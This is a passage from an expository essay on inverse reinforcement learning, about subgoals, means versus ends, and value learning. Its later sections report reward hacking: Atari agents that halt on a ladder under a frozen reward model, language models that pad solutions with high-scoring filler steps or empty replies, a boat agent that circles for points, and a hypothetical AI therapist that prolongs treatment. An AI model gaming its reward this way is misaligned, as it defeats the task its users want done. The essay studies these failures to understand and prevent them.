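The mouse results don't require changing rewards either. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal with one fixed reward rule and a state that includes the condition of its body. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or glucose level, has a set point. The animal's drive D is the distance of its internal state H from the set points, and the reward for an outcome K is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

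r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose a mouse has a thirst of 4 and a hunger of 3, where 0 is ideal for each, and its drive is √(thirst² + hunger²) = 5. A drink lowers thirst by 2, and a meal lowers hunger by 2.

| Condition of the mouse | Reward for a drink | Reward for a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst 4, hunger 3 | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| Thirst 2, hunger 3, after one drink | 0.61 | 1.37 |

If water and food were equally close, the mouse would drink first and then eat. In the labyrinth, with water in the maze and food in the cage, an observer would see the mouse go to the water port and then return to the cage. A switching model would describe this as a change from one reward function to another, although the rule for calculating reward stayed the same.

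Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal maximizing its discounted reward under this rule also minimizes its discounted distance from the set points. The result depends on discounting, because without it the total reward would depend only on where the animal's internal state started and ended, however far it strayed in between. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) describe the state space as a combination of internal and external states. In that space, being at the port while thirsty is a different state from being there after a long drink, just as standing at home with a loaf is a different state from standing there without one.

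The single reward function that scored −0.87 in the labyrinth depended only on place and action, so it could not take thirst into account. Its poor score shows only that place is not enough, and does not test this account. Ke and colleagues let location affect switching partly because a mouse far from the port has probably been away for some time and may be thirsty again. If the hidden label mainly stands in for thirst, adding thirst to the state could explain much of the switching that the label explains.

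None of these bodily needs obviously accounts for exploration. Yoshida and colleagues suggest combining their approach with artificial curiosity, which rewards an agent for visiting unexplored states. One fixed reward could include both bodily needs and curiosity, but then exploring would be an end in itself, alongside satisfying thirst. On either account, the mouse may want more than one thing for its own sake.

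### Planning for the next want

Any switching model can become a model with one reward function if we include the hidden label in the state and set R(s, z) = r_z(s). This looks like a change of notation, but it also changes the best plan. A person with this larger reward function allows for the chance that z will change:

Q(s, z, a) = r_z(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) P(z′ | z, s) V(s′, z′)

where the sum now runs over both the next state and the next label. PRISM's formula leaves out P(z′ | z, s), the chance of moving from one label to another. The two kinds of agent will act differently when the best way to satisfy the present want is a bad start on the next one.

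Suppose a town has two cash machines, and the bakery is four steps from home. The first machine is two steps from home in the opposite direction from the bakery, so it is six steps from the bakery. The second is three steps from home and two from the bakery. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same rewards as in the first errand example, the value of each plan when the person leaves home is as follows.

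| Plan | Wants change, no looking ahead | Only the bread matters | Likes every stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer machine | 8.1 | 2.82 | 4.57 |
| Machine near the bakery | 7.29 | 3.87 | 5.12 |

Someone who wants only cash until they have it goes to the nearer cash machine. Someone who wants bread goes to the machine near the bakery, and so does someone who values each stop for its own sake. Choosing the machine near the bakery is therefore evidence against the view that a person wants one thing at a time and ignores what comes next, but it doesn't show that they want the cash only as a means.

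People don't always look ahead even when they have a single task. Richter (2015), in *Pre-crastination*, discusses nine studies by Rosenbaum and colleagues in which participants chose one of two buckets and carried it to a target. They often took the nearer bucket, although this meant carrying it farther. Rosenbaum and colleagues attributed this to a wish to get the first part of the task done. According to *Pre-crastination and path planning* (2025), participants had been told to do whatever was easier. In a later experiment, reported in *Precrastination and Time Perspective* (2023), 76.5% of participants took the nearer bucket at least once, compared with 91.4% under added mental load.

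A subgoal can evidently attract people by itself, which gives some support to the local planning in PRISM's formula. But the participants were picking up a bucket because they had to deliver it, and the effect of mental load suggests that thinking past the current step takes effort. A walker who goes to the nearer cash machine may likewise have failed to think ahead to the bakery, which doesn't show that they wanted the cash for its own sake.

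*Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) describes the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that non-human animals can't consider drives they don't currently feel. This would mean that mice act only on their current wants. *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow* (2021) gives evidence against the hypothesis for some species, including western scrub jays, which appear to anticipate future needs. The same paper describes a "presentism bias" in people, whose current state can distort their predictions of what they will want later. Behaviour may lie between planning for one lasting reward and planning as if the present want will never end.

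Keramati and Gutkin point to animals that eat and drink before they have any detectable deficit. They also discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, apparently because their bodies were preparing for the usual drop. This makes much more sense if the animal has one lasting goal of staying near the right temperature than if each drive acts only on the current deficit.

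A flexible switching model could still reproduce this by learning that the cue triggers a separate intention to get warm. It would have more difficulty reproducing a response to unexpected news. Suppose the walker always uses the machine near the bakery, and one morning hears that the bakery has moved across town, closer to the other machine. If they change machines that same morning, before ever walking to the new bakery, a switching rule learned from earlier mornings can't explain the change, but a plan that already includes getting bread can.

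## The view that local rewards are steps toward one lasting goal

On the view that local rewards are steps toward one lasting goal, a walker on an errand to buy bread wants bread the whole time, and the subgoals only divide the plan into steps. For example, a walker who switches to a different cash machine on hearing that the bakery has moved is treating the machine as part of the plan. The view holds that the same is true of every subgoal on the errand.

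A plan can include a stop because the goal requires it or because it makes the planning easier. If the bakery takes only cash, even someone with unlimited time to think would stop at the cash machine first. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second kind, in which someone leaves work to post a letter but rarely goes straight from work to the post office. They could work out an efficient route, or they could head for a café where they sometimes stop before work, because they know how to get there and can easily plan the rest from there. A segmenting method applied to many such walks might well identify the café as a subgoal, although the person neither values it nor needs anything from it.

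### Why people break up a task

Planning takes much more computation as tasks grow. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, simulated a planner that had to rebuild the outline of a tower from blocks it couldn't move once it had placed them. When it searched for the whole sequence of placements, it checked about 81 arrangements on average for the smallest third of the towers and about 110,000 for the largest third. When it divided the tower into regions and planned one region at a time, it checked between 9 and 14 arrangements on the towers that every way of choosing regions could finish. Choosing the regions also took computation, so the real reduction was smaller than these figures suggest.

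The choice of subgoals also affects how fast a learner learns. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated learners finding their way through connected rooms. A learner that started with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned much faster than one with no routines, while one with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly. If people divide tasks in order to plan well, their subgoals should fall at places like doorways.

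Correa and colleagues tested this on 806 people, each of whom learned one of 30 networks of eight places, chosen at random. The screen showed the places at random positions around a circle, so distance on the screen didn't show how far apart they were in the network. During a journey, it showed only the links from the current place. Participants made 30 journeys between places with no direct link, mixed with short trips that the researchers chose so that the most useful stopping points weren't simply the most visited ones. The researchers then asked, for each of ten pairs of places, which place, if any, the participant would set as a subgoal on the way from one to the other.

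Correa and colleagues tested the theory that people choose subgoals to keep down the length of the route plus the time it takes to find it. This theory predicted people's answers better than two rival theories of what makes a good division of a task. A simpler rule, favouring places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places, predicted them better still. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like this rule as an easily computed approximation to choosing subgoals that save planning effort.

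The link between these answers and behaviour was fairly weak. When several routes were equally short, participants had taken a route through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions had also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about how often they use them.

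An experiment by Solway and colleagues shows more directly where a subgoal's appeal comes from. Forty people learned a town of ten places, each with exactly three neighbours, without seeing a map. They knew they would earn money for making deliveries between random places in as few steps as possible, and they first had to choose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. Participants made the two places that joined the halves of the town their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjustment for chance. They had no particular reason to like those two places other than their usefulness for the deliveries.

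People also seem to consider what will come after a subgoal, which the local planning in PRISM's formula leaves out. Binder and colleagues asked two groups of 100 people to choose which of two regions of a tower to build first. The two regions were about equally hard and made about equal progress, but one left a harder tower to finish. In both groups, models that included the effort after the first region predicted choices better than a model that didn't. About a quarter of participants said they rarely or never thought about later effort, and including it did not reliably improve predictions of their choices. In an earlier experiment, participants were asked which of two equally large regions seemed easier, and they picked the easier one 72.6% of the time. This shows that people can judge planning effort, not that they prefer to avoid it.

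Eye movements suggest that people may think about the intermediate points before they set off. Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026), in *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, gave 34 people 15 seconds to study a map before steering a virtual boat through it. The best predictor of where they looked was how important a square was for connecting parts of the map. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people form each want only after satisfying the previous one.

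People may not choose subgoals only to save effort at the time. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to produce shortest routes through the same 30 networks of places. The trained models came to favour routes through the central places that people choose as subgoals, without comparing how much effort different plans would take. People might also learn this preference from experience with efficient routes. Under either explanation, a place becomes a subgoal because it helps people reach other places.

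### One reward and a set of skills

To use this idea in IRL, an observer needs a way to describe the pieces of a plan without giving each piece its own reward. Reinforcement learning can describe them as options, the kind of skill that Michini and How suggested building from each subgoal. An option has a policy, a start condition that lists the states in which the person can begin, and a stopping rule that gives the chance of stopping in each state. For example, "walk to the bakery" can start anywhere in town, follows streets the person knows and stops at the bakery door. A single step counts as an option that stops after one action.

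PRISM, which Sheng and colleagues describe as performing "inverse option discovery", infers a separate reward for each option. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) instead models a person as having one reward function and a set of options for pursuing it. In its example, someone crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be fastest. An observer who assumed that the person had considered every possible action might infer that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

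In Cundy and Filan's model, the person applies the softmax rule to options instead of single actions. The value of an option, Q(s, o), is the total reward they can expect from starting option o in state s, including reward that comes after the option ends, if they keep choosing in the same imperfect way. In the errand example, the value of "walk to the cash machine" therefore includes the reward for getting the bread, whereas Michini and How's method counts reward only up to reaching the machine.

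The observer sees the steps but not the options. Three steps toward the bakery could be one use of "walk to the bakery" or three separate decisions. Cundy and Filan's algorithm lists every sequence of options that could have produced the record and adds up their probabilities:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Σ P(record | option sequence) × P(option sequence | R)

The last term is the product of the softmax probabilities of the options in the sequence.

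An invented example shows how this can change what the observer infers. Suppose the walker already has cash and goes three blocks along the main road to a square they know well, then to the bakery. A side street would have been quicker, and none of the three blocks was the best step for someone who wanted only bread. As on the circular street, a step has probability 0.8 if it is the best one and 0.1 if it isn't. If the walker plans one step at a time, the three blocks have probability 0.1³ = 0.001 if the walker wants only bread and 0.8³ = 0.512 if the walker also likes the square enough to go there first, so the walk is 512 times as likely in the second case.

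Suppose the walker also has the skill "go to the square", which they can start at any point on the way. They choose it with probability 0.8 if they like the square and 0.1 if they want only bread. In both cases, each single step toward the square has probability 0.1.

| Unseen sequence | Wants only bread | Also likes the square |
|---|---|---|
| The skill from the start | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| One step, then the skill | 0.01 | 0.08 |
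| Two steps, then the skill | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Three single steps | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.112 | 0.889 |

The walk is now only about eight times as likely for someone who likes the square as for someone who wants only bread, because the second person has to make one poor choice instead of three. An observer who already thought that few people would go out of their way for that square could reasonably conclude that this walker wanted only bread.

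### A taxi driver and a game of links

Cundy and Filan first tested the method on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid with four landmarks. The taxi can be in any of 25 cells, the passenger at any landmark or in the taxi, and the destination at any landmark, which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The reward is 20 for delivering the passenger, −1 for each move, and −10 for a failed attempt to pick up or put down the passenger. The observer knows all this, but not which cells, at most five, the driver can enter without the −1 penalty. These could be quiet roads or roads the driver enjoys. Cundy and Filan give the number of candidate reward functions as about 6.7 million, which seems to count each ordering of the same cells separately, since there are only 68,406 distinct sets of up to five cells.

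The simulated driver had skills for reaching cells beside the landmarks, but not for reaching the landmarks. Cundy and Filan compare this to someone who knows the way to work and gets to a place next door by going to work first. When the observer knew these skills, the hierarchical method kept assigning a high probability to the true reward as it received data from more trips. The standard method, which assumes step-by-step planning, gave the true reward a lower and lower probability as the data grew.

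In a harder version, the observer didn't know the driver's skills and considered every set of up to three skills, each for reaching one of 16 cells near the landmarks. After five trips, the hierarchical method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method. The experiment shows how badly an observer can go wrong by ignoring skills that a person has. It leaves open whether people plan this way, because the simulated driver planned exactly as the hierarchical method assumes.

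For evidence from people, Cundy and Filan used Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. West and Leskovec (2012), in *Human wayfinding in information networks*, had studied more than 30,000 paths from the game. Cundy and Filan gave their model player a reward of 20 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 per click, along with skills for reaching the pages that players visited most, such as "United States", "Europe" and "Earth". The model fitted best with about 150 of these skills. They then gave it the first few pages of a game and tested whether it could tell the target from a random page equally far from the player's current one. Its accuracy averaged 66%, compared with 62% without the skills and 50% for guessing. The model did about as well as West and Leskovec's method based on topic similarity, but not as well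 as their method using hand-designed features.

A gain of four percentage points is modest and doesn't by itself show that players plan in pieces. *Characterizing Human Planning on Large, Real-World Conceptual Networks* (Lan and Mattar, 2025) provides better evidence from more than 75,000 Wikispeedia games. Players going from "Asteroid" to "Viking" often passed through "Earth" or "Europe", even though neither was on a shortest path. In general, players favoured pages with many links early in the game and pages related to the target later. A model that first planned a route between clusters of articles, and then planned within each cluster, reproduced this change, while a model that used the same cues without dividing up the network did not.

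In the game, each player is given a page to reach. If a segmenting method returned "Europe" as a subgoal for someone playing from "Asteroid" to "Viking", we would therefore know that "Europe" was only a step.

### Parts of the task and parts of the plan

The cash machine differs from "Europe" and the café because the walker can't complete the errand without cash. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, model subgoals of this kind. In their simulated warehouse, a worker must collect one, two or three listed items for each delivery. Every action reduces the total reward by 2, and the destination adds 100 only once the worker has collected every item. Collecting an item brings no reward by itself, but even a perfect planner would have to stop for it.

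Nakahashi and colleagues showed 29 people eight workers' paths for each of 22 jobs and asked which lists of items the job involved. Their model also uses the Chinese restaurant process, but it groups whole paths that share a list of subgoals, where Michini and How group single actions. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.973, compared with 0.644 for a version that considered each path separately. Workers could pick up extra items if this added no steps, so an item collected on the way was much weaker evidence of what was on the list than one that required a detour. In one job, every path included item 5 and something else, and several paths included a detour to get item 5. People concluded that the list contained only item 5, and the model gave the same answer.

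In the warehouse, a detour is good evidence that the job requires an item, but in Cundy and Filan's model, a detour through the square may show only that the walker knows how to get there. Cundy and Filan note that Nakahashi and colleagues assume the task has a hierarchy, whereas they themselves assume that people impose one on it to make planning easier, even if the route is sometimes longer. The errand can include both kinds of stop. A walker who wants only bread will drop the machine if the bakery starts taking cards, and the square if they learn about the side street. The walker need not value either stop for itself, but an observer who confuses the two will wrongly predict which one the walker will drop.

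### What the observer has to assume

Cundy and Filan worry mainly about the number of option sequences. If any stretch of a record could be a single use of a skill, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide n steps. This gives 256 for the nine steps of the circular street and 524,288 for a walk of 20 steps. They dropped Wikispeedia paths of more than 20 steps, which made up less than 0.3% of the data, because of computing problems. They considered discarding unlikely sequences early, but note that this is safe only if one is very confident in the model of how people behave.

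But an observer who knows the skills doesn't have to list every sequence. In this model, the choice of skill depends only on the current state, so an algorithm can work through the record one step at a time, storing the total probability of reaching each point and reusing it. A nine-step record has only 45 stretches to check for each skill, and a 100-step record has 5,050.

Unknown skills are a more serious problem. There are |A|^|S| possible skills that fix one action in every state, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. (Cundy and Filan print this as |S|^|A|.) For the taxi driver, with six actions and 500 states, that number has 390 digits, and the observer would have to consider sets of such skills. Cundy and Filan made the problem manageable by allowing only 697 sets, and they say their search method won't extend to the 150 skills of the Wikispeedia model.

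The answer can also depend on which skills the observer assumes the person has. In the example of the square, assuming one more skill removed most of the evidence that the walker likes the square. If the walker lacks that skill and does like the square, an observer who assumes it may explain away a real preference. The psychological experiments give some guidance, since they suggest that people's subgoals tend to be well-connected places and bottlenecks. But Šošić and colleagues found that the softmax rule can itself make a doorway look like a subgoal, so inferring a subgoal there doesn't confirm that the person used the doorway as one.

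Some researchers have people make the structure of their behaviour explicit, so that an observer doesn't have to guess it. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, had participants write programs that produced sequences of actions, in a language that shows how each program divides into parts. In *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (2025), people demonstrate a task by choosing among skills predefined by the researchers. The observer then knows which skill the person chose at each point, but the person might have divided the task differently without the predefined list.

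The single lasting reward is also an assumption. In the experiments on deliveries, towers and links, the researchers or the game supplied the goal, so the results show how people pursue a goal they already have. They can't show that someone left alone for a morning has only one goal, and even if they do, the record might end before they reach it. Cundy and Filan's model keeps the reward function fixed throughout. If the walker starts wanting to sit by the river halfway through the errand, the model can represent that wish only if the state includes whatever caused it, as with the mouse's thirst.

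## The view that subgoals are enough, and what happens when a means is rewarded as an end

An app may be able to guide someone through the errand without determining whether they have one lasting goal. Directions to the cash machine, then the bakery, then home would help someone who wants only bread, as well as someone who likes every stop or whose wants change during the walk. People who think subgoals are enough expect much of the help machines give to be like this.

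### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In the Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasts two ways a machine might learn what a person wants. In ambitious value learning, the machine learns the person's preferences about long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Over months or years, it might choose very different subgoals from the person's own if they would serve those preferences better.

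In narrow value learning, the machine learns "the narrower subgoals and instrumental values I am pursuing". It might learn that someone is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new problems. The machine may correct mistakes the person would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't replace their short-term goals. In the errand example, a narrow assistant would point out a shorter way to the cash machine, while an ambitious one might conclude that the walker would be better off learning to bake.

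One argument for the narrow approach is that the ambitious one is so hard. A machine would have to infer people's preferences on questions they answer inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and on questions nobody has faced yet. Christiano doubts that there is a single fact about what a person wants in many of these cases, and he does not see a clear way to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. A narrow preference, such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday, is much easier to infer, and the person can complain if the machine books the wrong day.

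Some researchers use "narrow value learning" more broadly, for any method that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain. The machine doesn't have to represent anyone's preferences, so simply copying a demonstration would count. Most IRL would count too, since it usually aims to reproduce a demonstrated skill or extend it slightly. By this standard, the subgoals from a segmenting method are good enough if a machine using them runs the errand well in towns like the one where the person walked.

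Christiano also raises a doubt about the narrow approach. Machines may eventually make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans, including ones no person would have thought of. An assistant that only helps with people's own subgoals might seem unable to provide such plans.

Christiano replies that some of the subgoals people already have are very general. People want to stay in control of the machines they use, gain resources, and better understand what they want. A machine could use all its ability to pursue these subgoals and leave the person to decide later what to do with the results. It could also help people avoid errors when they think about their values, without knowing in advance what they will conclude. Christiano expects effective narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, but acknowledges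 that the relationship between the two problems is poorly understood.

Gaining resources is a difficult example for this reply, because we can't easily judge how much of a resource someone needs without some idea of what they will use it for. A walker who wants a loaf of bread needs only enough cash to buy it. But a machine that had learned only that the walker seeks cash would have no reason to stop collecting it.

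### Mixing value into reward

Marklund and colleagues analyse what happens when a machine maximises a reward function that partly rewards means as ends. Rewarding means this way is an easy mistake to make because people choose by value.

Their model runs indefinitely, and they judge a policy by its average reward per step. If r* is the best possible average, the value of a state is the total amount by which future rewards under the best policy are expected to exceed r* per step:

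V*(s) = E[ (R(s₀) − r*) + (R(s₁) − r*) + … | s₀ = s ]

They define this sum as the limit of discounted sums as γ approaches 1. A proxy is a reward function that a machine uses in place of the true one. A proxy R̂ conflates reward and value to degree κ, a number above 0 and at most 1, if some positive rescaling and shift of it gives

(1 − κ)R(s) + κV*(s)

At κ = 1 the proxy is equivalent to the value function, since rescaling and shifting don't change the best policy.

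The example in Marklund and colleagues' paper has three states: the common state, with reward 0; the instrumental goal, with reward −1; and the terminal goal, with a large reward M. When an agent in the common state tries to move to the instrumental goal, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the instrumental goal, it can always move to the terminal goal. The agent can stay in either of the first two states indefinitely, but from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

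This could describe a robot that repeats the errand for someone who wants only bread. The common state is waiting at home until the bakery has bread, the instrumental goal is the cash machine, and the terminal goal is being home with a fresh loaf. Each step at the machine costs the person 1, perhaps in parking charges. The trip from the machine to the bakery and then home takes a single step, to keep the example to three states.

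Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. The robot waits at home for 100 steps on average, then spends one step at the machine and one at home with the loaf. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best possible. Now suppose the robot's proxy assigns the cash machine a reward of 1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct.

| What the robot does | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
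|---|---|---|
| Waits at home forever | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the full cycle | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stays at the cash machine forever | 1 | −1 |

A robot that maximises the proxy goes to the cash machine and stays there. The person gets no bread and pays for parking forever, which is the worst possible outcome in the example.

A small error in the proxy is enough to cause this. Relative to waiting at home, being at the machine has a value of 18.6 and having the loaf has a value of 19.8. These values are close because a robot at the machine can get the loaf with certainty in one step. A degree of conflation κ of about 0.10 therefore raises the reward at the machine from −1 to 1, while the reward for the loaf hardly changes. The robot starts to prefer staying at the machine once κ exceeds about 0.06.

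Marklund and colleagues prove that no degree of conflation is safe for every M and ε. However small κ is, any policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

A rough calculation shows why. For small ε, the value at the machine is close to M, so conflation adds about κM to the reward there. The robot can collect this at every step it stays. Staying is better than repeating the cycle if κM covers the cost of 1 and also exceeds the cycle's average, which is about εM:

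κM > 1 + εM, or κ > 1/M + ε

A more valuable loaf reduces the first term on the right, and a longer wait reduces the second, so we can make the threshold as low as we like. With a loaf worth 200 and an average wait of 250 steps, conflation of 1% is enough. The proof uses stricter conditions, with ε below κ/3 and M above 9/κ².

The same mistake is harmless if bread is easy to get. If the robot never had to wait more than one step at home, the cycle would take three steps and the proxy would give it an average reward of 7 per step, so it would still run the errand despite the reward of 1 at the machine. Staying at the machine is better under that proxy only when the average wait exceeds 19 steps. Marklund and colleagues conclude that conflation is most dangerous when an agent can rarely reach high-reward states but can often visit other states with high value and low reward. This leaves many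 situations in which treating means as ends does little damage.

The theorem covers only the three-state example and only average reward over unlimited time. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work, and they expect real learned reward functions not to fit their definition of conflation exactly. But the trap can also arise with discounted reward. Suppose that in the original errand, with its discount factor of 0.9, a proxy also gives a reward of p for every step at the cash machine. Staying there forever is worth p/(1 − 0.9) = 10p, while leaving for the bakery after one step is worth p + 8.1. The robot stays if p is more than 0.9, which is less than a tenth of the reward of 10 for the bread.

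A common way to learn a reward function is to ask people to choose between pairs of short clips of behaviour, assuming that they judge only what happens within each clip. If people also consider what the clips lead to, the method can conflate value with reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this case, when each clip shows a single step and the comparisons link all the states, with unlimited data the method learns the value function itself, apart from a constant. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, a robot trained with that function as its reward would stay at the cash machine for any M above about 1.01.

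This result concerns choices between clips, so it doesn't show that segmenting methods conflate reward and value. The local rewards in Michini and How's method have a different form, but they could create the same trap if someone gave a robot their sum. With a reward of c at the machine and c at home with the loaf, staying at the machine would earn c per step, while repeating the full cycle would earn only about 0.02c per step. Their method gives every subgoal the same constant, so the sum wouldn't reflect that the loaf matters more.

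### Agents that stopped at a means

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) provide a real example of an agent that got stuck partway through a task. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, they trained agents to play nine video games without giving them the score. A neural network called a reward model learned from choices between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the agents maximised the reward it predicted. In most of the experiments, a program made the choices according to the game's real score.

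Normally the reward model kept learning while the agent played. The researchers also took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the new agents' predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed, and they did much worse than agents whose reward models had kept learning.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video in which the predicted reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder, and the agent then stays there instead of continuing. They interpret this as a conflation of reward and value. The top rung is easy to return to, like the cash machine, while completing the level ends the game and any further reward.

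Ibarz and colleagues instead say that the reward model was imprecise about when rewards occurred and that the agent learned to exploit this. The two explanations are compatible. A clip in which the player gets the key may also show the end of the climb, so a model that learns only which clip is better can easily credit the wrong moment. If the program chose between the clips here, as seems likely, nobody was choosing the ladder for what it would lead to. A means can apparently be rewarded just because it comes shortly before the end it serves.

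The researchers found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued, annotators could mark down the bad behaviour as it appeared. Similarly, a user who saw a robot standing at a cash machine all day would presumably tell it to move on. The finding supports the narrow approach, since Christiano also expects assistants to keep gathering data and asking their users questions.

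Marklund and colleagues worry that such corrections would have to be made one subgoal at a time. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute, then gradually longer. A system that had learned to treat these early successes as rewarding might repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward. If the provider fixed this, the system might get stuck on another intermediate step. This failure would be harder to spot than a robot at a cash machine, since each session would look like reasonable treatment.

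*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in language models trained on mathematics problems with a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a written solution. When training added the scores together, models learned to write preliminary thinking steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. For one model, training collapsed after 25 updates. After 80, its average score on five benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training.

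Cheng and colleagues then judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so a model could gain nothing by adding high-scoring steps. The average rose to 49.3, but after about 270 updates the model began to exploit the scores in another way, by giving irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." Supplying the correct answers to a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models can also raise their total reward by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies rewards only the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, which stops the total from growing with the length of the solution. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) instead ties the intermediate rewards closely to the final result, and its models avoided the repetition and falling accuracy seen with two other methods. These experiments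 used scores for reasoning steps, not subgoals inferred from someone's behaviour, but they are still good evidence that rewarding useful steps can go wrong when an agent can collect the rewards without finishing the task.

### Waypoints and standing rewards

A subgoal can be something to reach only once. A robot that treats the cash machine as a waypoint goes there and then heads for the bakery. But if the robot is rewarded for every step it spends at the machine, it earns more the longer it stays.

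A formula from Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, covers both cases. It gives the value of an option as

E[ C(s₁) + γC(s₂) + … + γᴷ⁻¹C(s_K) + γᴷ⁻¹Z(s_K) ]

where K is the step at which the option stops. The agent collects C at every step and Z only once, when it stops. A standing reward for the cash machine belongs in C, and a reward for a waypoint belongs in Z.

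In the three-state example, a robot that treats the machine and then the loaf as waypoints has no reason to wait at the machine. It repeats the full cycle and achieves the best true average of 0.19, however large a number Z assigns to the machine. In the first table of the errand, the person who likes every stop also keeps moving, because they get the reward of 3 only once at each stop. If they got 3 for every step spent at the cash machine, staying there forever would be worth 30, and they would never reach the bakery.

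Rewarding an agent only on arrival doesn't prevent looping if the agent can arrive again. Marklund and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the agent earned rewards for hitting targets along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. A robot rewarded for each arrival at a cash machine could likewise step away and come back. To avoid this, the robot has to remember which waypoints it has reached and stop counting them.

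Michini and How's algorithm treats local rewards as standing rewards while inferring them, so a pause at the bakery counter counts as evidence for a subgoal. But they propose turning each subgoal into an option, which has a stopping condition, and Michini's quadrotor flew past its four subgoals as waypoints. The conflation theorem is therefore not an objection to using segmented demonstrations in this way, but it is a reason not to combine the local rewards into one permanent reward function.

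One can also reward good steps instead of good places. The advantage of an action, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is zero for the best action and negative for any other. In the three-state example, moving on from the cash machine has an advantage of 0 and staying there has an advantage of −1.19, so a robot that maximised advantage would leave. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues showing that the best policies stay the same when the exact advantage function serves as the reward. In Knox and colleagues' tests, however, agents performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage function.

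Another weakness of waypoints is that they specify where a robot should go but not what it should avoid on the way. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room, and reaching a goal in the other gives a reward of 1, but every step through one part of the first room carries a penalty of 1. An option that takes the shortest path to the doorway goes straight through the penalised area, while one that also takes account of the task's own reward goes around it. When the researchers added each option to a planner that was given the true rewards, the planner found the best route in both cases, but with the shortest-path option it took longer than with single moves alone.

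Sutton and colleagues' remedy, the reward-respecting subtask, uses the original reward as C and adds a bonus to Z for stopping in a particular kind of state. This works well if the designer already has the original reward function. But an observer with only a list of subgoals from a segmenting method doesn't have that function, and the narrow approach was supposed to have the advantage of not needing it.

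The same problem arises in the town with two cash machines. A robot whose next waypoint is "any cash machine" goes to the nearer one, which reduces the value of the errand from 3.87 to 2.82 for someone who wants only bread. Setting the waypoint at the machine near the bakery avoids this loss as long as the bakery stays where it is.

The loss from following a waypoint depends on what has changed. If the bakery starts taking cards, a robot that still visits the cash machine makes one unnecessary stop. In the original errand, that stop reduces the value of setting out from 8.1 to 7.29, but the person still gets their bread. If the cash machine is out of order, the robot needs a substitute, and the list of waypoints doesn't help it choose one. A robot that knows the person wants bread could borrow the money or try a shop that takes cards, while one that knows only the waypoint can at best look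 for another cash machine.

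## Why behaviour within one segment cannot separate a means from an end

A robot can't learn that the person wants bread just by watching the walk to the cash machine. Someone who wants bread and someone who wants only cash can walk there in exactly the same way, no matter how many mornings the robot watches.

### One number at the machine

Suppose the reward of 10 comes at the bakery, five steps beyond the cash machine, and ends the errand. The discount factor is still 0.9. There is no reward before the machine, and every route to the bakery goes through the machine because the bakery takes only cash.

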